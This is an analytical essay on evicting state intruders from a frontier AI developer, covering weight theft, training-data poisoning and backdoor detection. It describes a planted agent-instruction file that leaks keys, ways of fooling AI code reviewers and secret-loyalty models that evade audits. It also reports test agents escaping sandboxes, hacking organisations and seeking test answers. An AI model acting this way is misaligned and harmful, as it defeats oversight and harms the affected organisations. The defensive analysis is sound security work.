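A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has everything the pump maker had to clean, including an identity system, firewalls and years of old email, plus the models themselves. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it. An intruder could also change what the model learns. The nearest earlier case is the SVR's alteration of Orion, but engineers could read Orion's code line by line, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

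### No confirmed state intrusion so far

As of early December 2026, no public source confirms that a state has broken into the systems a frontier developer uses to train or store its models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The hackers manipulated Claude into doing the work but did not breach Anthropic's own systems, according to PCQuest's *The First AI-Powered Cyberattack*.

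Hackers have come closer to AI developers through their suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* describes a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software infrastructure that put backdoors on developers' computers. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The SVR's 2023 intrusion into Microsoft, which also trains AI models, reached email and source code, but no public evidence connects it to model training.

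The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, since Salt Typhoon's operators were active for about three years before anyone announced it.

### What an intruder could hold

| Part | What the intruder could hold | What is different from the earlier cases | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and cloud identities | Passwords, forged logins, credentials added to cloud applications | One researcher's account may open code, data and the training cluster | The developer, except for the identity provider's own servers |
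| Code and build systems | A changed line of training code or a doctored outside package | The change can affect every later model as well as the software | The developer, though it relies on outsiders to maintain many packages |
| Training clusters | Altered firmware in servers, management controllers, AI chips or switches | Machines combine their results during training, so one altered machine can influence the whole model | The developer if it owns the machines, otherwise the cloud provider; the chipmaker for the chips |
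| Weight storage | A copy of the weights, or permission to overwrite them | No reset can cancel a stolen copy | The developer and whoever hosts the storage |
| Outside software services | Keys that connect sales, staff and chat tools to company data | A large company may use hundreds of them | The vendor |
| Cloud, data-centre, data and testing partners | The partner's own management network | The intruder may never need to enter the developer's network | The partner |
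| AI agents' credentials | Keys that let agents change code and start jobs | Agents work in large numbers and at all hours | The developer |

A developer can order its staff to rebuild its own build servers. If it rents its training cluster, it must ask the cloud provider to rebuild the machines that manage the cluster, and the provider may be reluctant because other customers depend on those machines. Even if the contract gives the developer a right to inspect them, its engineers will see only what the provider shows them.

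The AI chips are even harder to clear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, calls for each chip to protect the model even when an intruder controls the server around it. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area of the server's main processor for part of this protection, so a developer can't clear the chips without also clearing the servers. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that discovers an intruder has to work with the chips it has.

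A developer can also be wrong about a partner's network when no intruder is involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during security tests, which ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the earliest incident dated to April, and neither company knew about the connection until extra monitoring revealed it. The machines were separate from Anthropic's internal systems. But two specialist companies overlooked an open internet connection, so they could also overlook one that an intruder had opened on purpose.

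### Credentials that belong to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug, testing the fix and starting a training job. To do this, it needs credentials for the code repository, the cluster and often the company's chat system.

Investigators lose some of their usual clues when an intruder uses an AI agent's key. Volt Typhoon's operators may have kept to office hours to blend in with staff, but an intruder using an agent's key can work at 3 a.m. without looking odd. An engineer can tell investigators that a login wasn't theirs, but for an agent, investigators need task-by-task records that the intruder couldn't edit. If a developer runs 5,000 agent tasks a day, an investigation of the past 90 days has to account for 450,000 tasks.

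Short-lived credentials help a good deal, because a stolen key that expires after an hour is soon useless. But staff first have to regain control of the service that issues the keys, as with a federation server, or the intruder can issue their own.

Agents also make possible a new kind of foothold made of ordinary text. Many coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each task. An intruder could add a sentence telling agents to copy their settings "for debugging" to a test server that the intruder controls. Even if the company then changed every credential, the next agent to start work would read the file and copy its new key to that server. No antivirus program would flag the sentence, and changing the credentials again wouldn't remove it. Before issuing new keys, staff have to check everything that agents read automatically.

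Intruders could also get in through the software that connects agents to other systems. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that researchers at Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol. Five that they had made public had fixes, but many they had reported privately did not. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic itself.

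### The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to break into part of Anthropic in 2026. It had permission to try under a programme that lets researchers test the company's systems and report flaws. The agents got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

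According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral presented this as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, staff and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's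 own software. That account and the 12-hour figure could both be right if the 12 hours cover only the attempt that worked.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the result's implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data. Both had a commercial interest, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic listed its shares less than a month later. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story.

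Anthropic then disabled the affected software and switched it back on after the vendor confirmed a fix. This is the most useful detail for eviction, because Anthropic could close the connection itself but depended on the vendor to say that the product was safe. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. How strongly that suggests nobody did depends on how far back the logs go, including any that only the vendor holds, and neither company has published this. Nobody has named the vendors.

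Cathedral wanted to publicise its access, so the episode is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would detect an intruder who wanted to stay. An unnamed US official told the Post that if a new startup could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind".

### How secure developers are trying to be

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. A developer at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. A later RAND report extended the scale to research know-how, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy who read Anthropic's Slack messages might learn some of it without accessing the model weights.

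Thiergart and colleagues published draft requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5) in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft doesn't commit either company to meeting the requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

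The draft would keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves, which are isolated networks that run only approved, signed code and physically limit how fast data can leave. An intruder could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A speed limit does much less against tampering, because a changed line of training code is tiny and enters the network rather than leaving it. Allowing only signed code to run is the better defence, provided the reviewers notice the change before they sign it.

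### A clean network can produce a tampered model

An intruder who wanted to plant a hidden behaviour in a model could:

- add documents to the training data
- change the training code so that it inserts poisoned examples as it runs, leaving the stored data clean
- retrain the finished model briefly and save the result over the original weights

Rebuilding the network removes none of these changes, because the company has to copy its data, code and weights to the new one. Deleting the tampered model may not be enough either, because developers often use one model's output to train the next, and researchers have found that a model can pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

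The usual example of a hidden behaviour is a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. For a developer whose agents write much of its code, the worst case might be a model that adds a security flaw whenever it works on the login system. Even if the company had evicted the intruder completely, these new flaws would give the intruder a way back in.

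### How little poisoned data it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

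The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Someone checking documents at random would almost certainly miss them. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), that model's 260 billion tokens would make up 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

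Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and today's frontier models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. The same researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further for a particular purpose). In those tests, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. In another test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, so a developer can't count on clean training to weaken a backdoor.

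The experiment was about outsiders who plant documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. An intruder inside the developer's network can add documents directly to the data after the company has filtered it, and can add thousands if 250 aren't enough.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

A developer that suspects tampering can test the model itself. The methods have improved quickly, but mostly on small models with simple backdoors.

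Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise training data, especially poisoned examples. It prompts a model with special markers from its chat format and collects the output. It then picks out suspicious fragments and tests whether each one dominates the model's attention and makes its replies unusually predictable, as a trigger would. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

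The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It is less reliable for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code is different each time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on the memorisation step. In its experiment, a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's special markers may draw out more related text. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

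Another method examines the model's weights without running it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and looked for words to which the new weights had become unusually sensitive. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. The method also needs an original model that the auditor trusts, which a developer may not have if the intruder was present during the first round of training.

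Triggers that aren't a fixed phrase are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this behaviour and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models, without looking at their weights. None revealed the loyalty when the researchers knew only that the models might have one, or even when they knew what activated it. When they knew which politician the models favoured, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

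Screening the training data worked better. Another AI model rated samples of the data for suspicious content and detected poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than when the share was higher. In the 260 million documents mentioned above, 250 poisoned ones would be about one in a million. A monitor that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would also raise about 260,000 false alarms.

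Developers can also monitor a model for a backdoor activating. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its method almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one in laboratory tests. Such monitoring would contain a backdoor without removing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the parts of a model that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows, so switching them off may leave that behaviour in place. Switching off certain other parts did suppress it in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

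Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar reviews earlier proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights will reveal. Nobody has proved this for an attacker who can only poison the training data, and one researcher argues that an auditor can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn from examples. Investigators therefore need to establish whether the intruder could overwrite the stored weights or only add to the training data.

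### Going back to a trusted copy

A developer doesn't have to rely on these tests alone if it can show where a model came from. If it recorded a hash of every saved version of the weights on a system the intruder couldn't reach, it can check whether a file has changed since then. A matching hash doesn't show whether the intruder tampered with the data or code that produced the weights.

A software maker can build a release twice and compare the results, but this rarely works for a large model. The chips that train the model don't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding differences grow over a long training run, and two runs produce different weights even if nobody tampered with either. The second run could also cost as much as the first.

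The developer could instead go back to data, code and weights saved before the break-in and resume training from there. Like the German parliament with its backups, it would need to know when the intruder arrived. If its estimate were off by a few months, it could throw away good work or start again from a tampered model.

Even with the right date, a developer would still be exposed to poisoned documents that someone had planted on the web without entering its network. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers isolate all outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review, but they concede that today's best screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

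## Could the developer restore a clean state? A worked example

A hypothetical frontier developer has 3,000 employees and rents a training cluster that costs $20 million a day, whether or not it is running. In March its security staff discover that a state intruder has been on the network for a year. The intruder has 15 footholds: ten in accounts and ordinary servers, three on appliances such as firewalls, and two in firmware or at suppliers. The developer doesn't know the total. All these numbers are illustrative.

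### Three responses

The developer could remove only the footholds it knows about. After three weeks, its investigators have a 90% chance of having found any given foothold in an account or server, 60% for one on an appliance, and 30% for one in firmware or at a supplier. The chance that they have found all 15 footholds is under 1%.

The developer could instead do a full reset. Staff would retake control of the identity system, replace every password, key and token, including those that AI agents use, and reimage the appliances. This would also remove many undiscovered footholds. The cluster would have to stop for ten days because every training job depends on credentials that are being changed.

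The most thorough response is a staged rebuild like the pump maker's. The developer sets up a separate environment with its own identity system and admits only source code, training data, model weights and outside software packages that staff have inspected. Meanwhile, researchers keep working in the old environment, but more slowly, and lose the equivalent of 60 days of the cluster's work.

| Response | Time | Research lost | Chance that no foothold survives |
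|---|---|---|---|
| Remove known footholds | 5 weeks | 1 day of the cluster, or $20 million | Under 1% |
| Full reset | 8 weeks | 10 days, or $200 million | 29% |
| New environment | 9 months | 60 days, or $1.2 billion | 81% |

The rebuild costs $1 billion more than the reset and is 52 percentage points more likely to succeed. It is worth the extra money if a surviving foothold would cost the developer more than about $1.9 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the computing, data and engineering for a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the price of replacing one model wouldn't justify the rebuild. But the paper also warns that theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. A company may not count that as its own loss, so it could reasonably choose the reset when its government would prefer the rebuild.

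A developer that chooses the rebuild should still do the reset first, because its staff will be working on the old network for another nine months.

Nine months may also be too short. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues stress that to do this, developers must start on the buildings and hardware years earlier, so a company that starts planning on the day it finds an intruder is too late to meet the six-month target.

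### Working the odds

The reset's 29% assumes that staff have a 98% chance of removing each account or server foothold, 90% for each appliance and 70% for each foothold in firmware or at a supplier. If the removals are independent, the calculation has four steps:

1. All ten account and server footholds: 0.98¹⁰, or 82%
2. All three appliance footholds: 0.9³, or 73%
3. Both firmware or supplier footholds: 0.7², or 49%
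4. All 15: 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.49, or 29%

A foothold could cross into the rebuilt system through code, data, weights or outside packages. If staff have a 95% chance of keeping each of these four channels clean, their chance of keeping all four clean is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| **Full reset** | **29%** |
| Staff remove every account and server foothold for certain | 36% |
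| Each firmware or supplier foothold has a 90% chance of removal | 48% |
| The intruder has a third firmware or supplier foothold | 20% |
| **New environment** | **81%** |
| Each channel has a 99% chance of staying clean | 96% |
| Each channel has a 90% chance | 66% |
| Data and weights have an 80% chance each | 58% |
| There are 24 channels, at 95% each | 29% |

Most of the risk to the reset comes from the two footholds in firmware or at suppliers, the places the developer is least able to inspect.

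The rebuild is less sensitive to any one estimate. It beats the reset as long as each channel has more than a 74% chance of staying clean. The 95% figure is probably too high for data and weights, because today's tests are poor at finding hidden behaviours, but even at 80% for each of those two, the rebuild is twice as likely to work as the reset. The developer could also train a new model from inspected data instead of keeping the old weights. That removes one channel and raises the chance of success to 86%, but requires another training run.

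Exceptions are the bigger danger. One team wants its old chat history, another needs a link to a data supplier, and each request seems harmless alone. With 24 such channels, the developer has spent $1.2 billion and has the same odds of success as with a reset.

### One cause behind several failures

Multiplying the chances for each channel assumes that the channels fail for unrelated reasons, but one administrator may approve every transfer into the new environment. If the intruder has recruited that person or controls their laptop, the quality of the inspections hardly matters.

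Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and the developer left it out when it estimated 95% for each channel. The chance of a clean rebuild then falls from 81% to 73%. Raising every channel to 99% brings it to only 86%, and even perfect inspection can't raise it above 90%.

The effect is different if the 95% already allows for a bad administrator. If that one person accounts for 3 points of each channel's 5% risk, the chance that none of the four channels fails is about 89%, compared with 81% if failures are independent. The chance is higher because the channels tend to fail together. A shared cause is therefore most dangerous when each team estimates the risk to its own channel and assumes that somebody else has checked the people and tools they all use.

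A shared supplier can cause the same problem. If one cloud provider hosts both the old environment and the new one, an intruder in the provider's management network may reach both. Thiergart and colleagues warn of coordinated attacks on a developer's software and training data, which would compromise two of the four channels at once.

The developer can reduce these risks by using a different provider for the new environment and requiring two people to approve each transfer. Two approvals help much less if both people log in through the same compromised identity system. The developer has few alternatives to its chipmaker, so some shared risk will remain.

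### Reasons for confidence

A frontier developer has some advantages over the earlier victims. Its systems are young, so it should have fewer forgotten routers and inherited networks than a telephone company that grew through decades of mergers. It may also define much of its infrastructure in code, which means software builds the servers, accounts and firewall rules from text files. Staff can then quickly replace a suspect server or spot an account that isn't in the files. They still have to inspect the files, because one malicious line could put a foothold on every new server.

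Ownership is also concentrated, so a chief executive can stop a training run and pay for a rebuild, whereas the Salt Typhoon clean-up needed at least nine carriers to act. Developers can afford scarce specialists too. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

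Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, showed in July 2026 how fast such a company can rebuild. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines. The models then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

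They also left pieces of the test's code on many machines, and responders couldn't reliably tell these from real rootkits. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that responders rebuilt every system they were unsure about, which was about a third of the company's infrastructure. The attack reportedly began on 11 July and an industry post-mortem described the rebuilding on 27 July, so the work took at most 16 days.

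That post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), credits replacing credentials in bulk, replacing servers instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline. Rob T. Lee, one of its authors, argued in an article for the training company SANS that rebuilding from clean images is better than reconstructing an attack path from unreliable evidence.

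The case supports rebuilding when in doubt, but it is much weaker evidence about patient spies. The intrusion lasted about four days, the agents left encryption keys behind, and they wanted test answers rather than lasting access. A state intruder with a year to prepare could have altered the clean images too.

Some writers on AI security are optimistic about the wider problem of securing model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, says that avoiding significant gaps is "highly challenging" but that developers could complete most of its urgent measures within about a year if they made them a priority. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that enough investment and a partnership with government could solve the problem, though reaching Level 5 might take five years of research and development. Both are mainly about keeping intruders out, which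 matters for eviction because a developer that can't keep an intruder out will struggle to stop it from returning.

### What AI reviewers can add

AI labour may be the developer's largest advantage, because inspecting a year of code changes by hand is close to impossible. If the developer's staff and agents make 2,000 changes a day, there are 730,000 from the past year to check. A hundred engineers who spend ten minutes on each change can check 24,000 a week. But the developer makes another 14,000 each week, so the engineers would need 73 weeks to catch up.

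If AI reviewers could clear 99% of the old changes, the engineers would have 7,300 left to read, which is less than two days' work. Hugging Face saw a similar gain in its investigation when its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it said would usually take days.

A fast review can still miss malicious changes. Suppose the intruder made three and the AI has a 90% chance of catching each. The chance of catching all three is only 73%, and raising it to 95% would require about a 98.3% chance of catching each. Adding a second AI reviewer with the same 90% rate would raise the chance of catching all three to 97%, but only if the two reviewers made unrelated mistakes. Two copies of one model will probably miss the same things.

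An intruder can also write code to deceive an AI reviewer, and Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats a developer must screen for. If the developer uses its own model as the reviewer, the intruder may have tampered with that model. One AI reviewer that inspects all four channels would also be a shared cause of failure, like the administrator.

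The developer should therefore use at least two models from different companies, run them on clean machines, and test them before an intrusion. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the work was blocked by their safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own infrastructure, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence inside the company. A frontier developer could switch off such safeguards in its own model, but it has reason to distrust that model.

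### Reasons for doubt

Much of a developer's infrastructure may change before the security team can inspect it. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* expects AI agents to differ enough from human researchers that companies may have to build new infrastructure for them, or use existing systems in less secure ways. Its author is unsure how strong this pressure will be. If it is strong, engineers will keep asking for new tools and connections while the security team is still checking the old ones, and the four channels could soon become 24.

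Competition makes it hard to refuse those requests. A rival can continue training during the 60 days that the invented developer loses. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says developers need to isolate their systems, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026), summarising a Financial Times report in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that these measures could slow their work on new models. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, security that can withstand a state would probably also slow safety research a lot, so even employees who worry about the risks may resist it.

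The Financial Times reported that security assessments put both companies at or below Level 3 on RAND's scale, which is enough to stop criminals but not the most capable states. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described state attackers who use new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them. On that evidence, an evicted intruder of this kind could probably break in again.

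Spending more may not solve the problem either. The experts RAND consulted ranged from those who thought Level 3 was enough against anyone to those who thought "no system could ever present a significant hurdle" to the top states' highest-priority operations. If the second group is right, the 81% applies only to the day the new environment opens.

The developer also has to vet its own agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents did several things that an intruder does, though they weren't working for a foreign state. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier, and had also seen agents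 reach the internet without permission.

Investigators looking for a spy on such a network would have to separate the spy's activity from the agents' own misbehaviour. An agent could also open an unapproved connection out of the new environment, adding a channel that the developer hasn't counted.

### The weight store and the rest of the company

A developer can become confident that the small enclave storing its weights is clean long before it can be confident about the whole company. Suppose the enclave has two channels, each with a 98% chance of staying clean, while the whole company has 20, each with a 95% chance. The enclave then has a 96% chance of being clean, compared with 36% for the company.

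Thiergart and colleagues' draft makes such a high figure more plausible by restricting what happens inside each enclave. Nobody may write code interactively there. Each enclave occupies a single site, and large data transfers leave it on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Developers could also check a model's replies, since an intruder who controls the machines that run the model might hide pieces of its weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks that aim to make this theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. That would give defenders more time to find the intruder, but it wouldn't remove any foothold.

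The two figures measure different things, so a developer should never quote the enclave's figure as if it covered the whole company. Under the draft, agents outside the enclave can run experimental code that hasn't had a full human review. An intruder there could slip a change into a program that staff later sign and admit to the enclave. The intruder could also steal valuable research. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year's worth of stolen research could cut a rival's computing needs to roughly a third.

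Neither an enclave nor a rebuild can recall weights that the intruder has already copied. A 30% chance that this happened during the year before discovery is still 30% when the new environment opens. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the environment is clean and the weights were never copied is 57%, compared with 81% for a clean environment alone. Nevo and colleagues noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already been "irreversibly leaked".

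Whoever has the copy could remove the model's safeguards and share it. They could also test it privately to find text that reliably manipulates it, then plant that text where the developer's agents will read it. The developer should keep agents that run on the copied model away from the new environment's most sensitive credentials until it has replaced that model.
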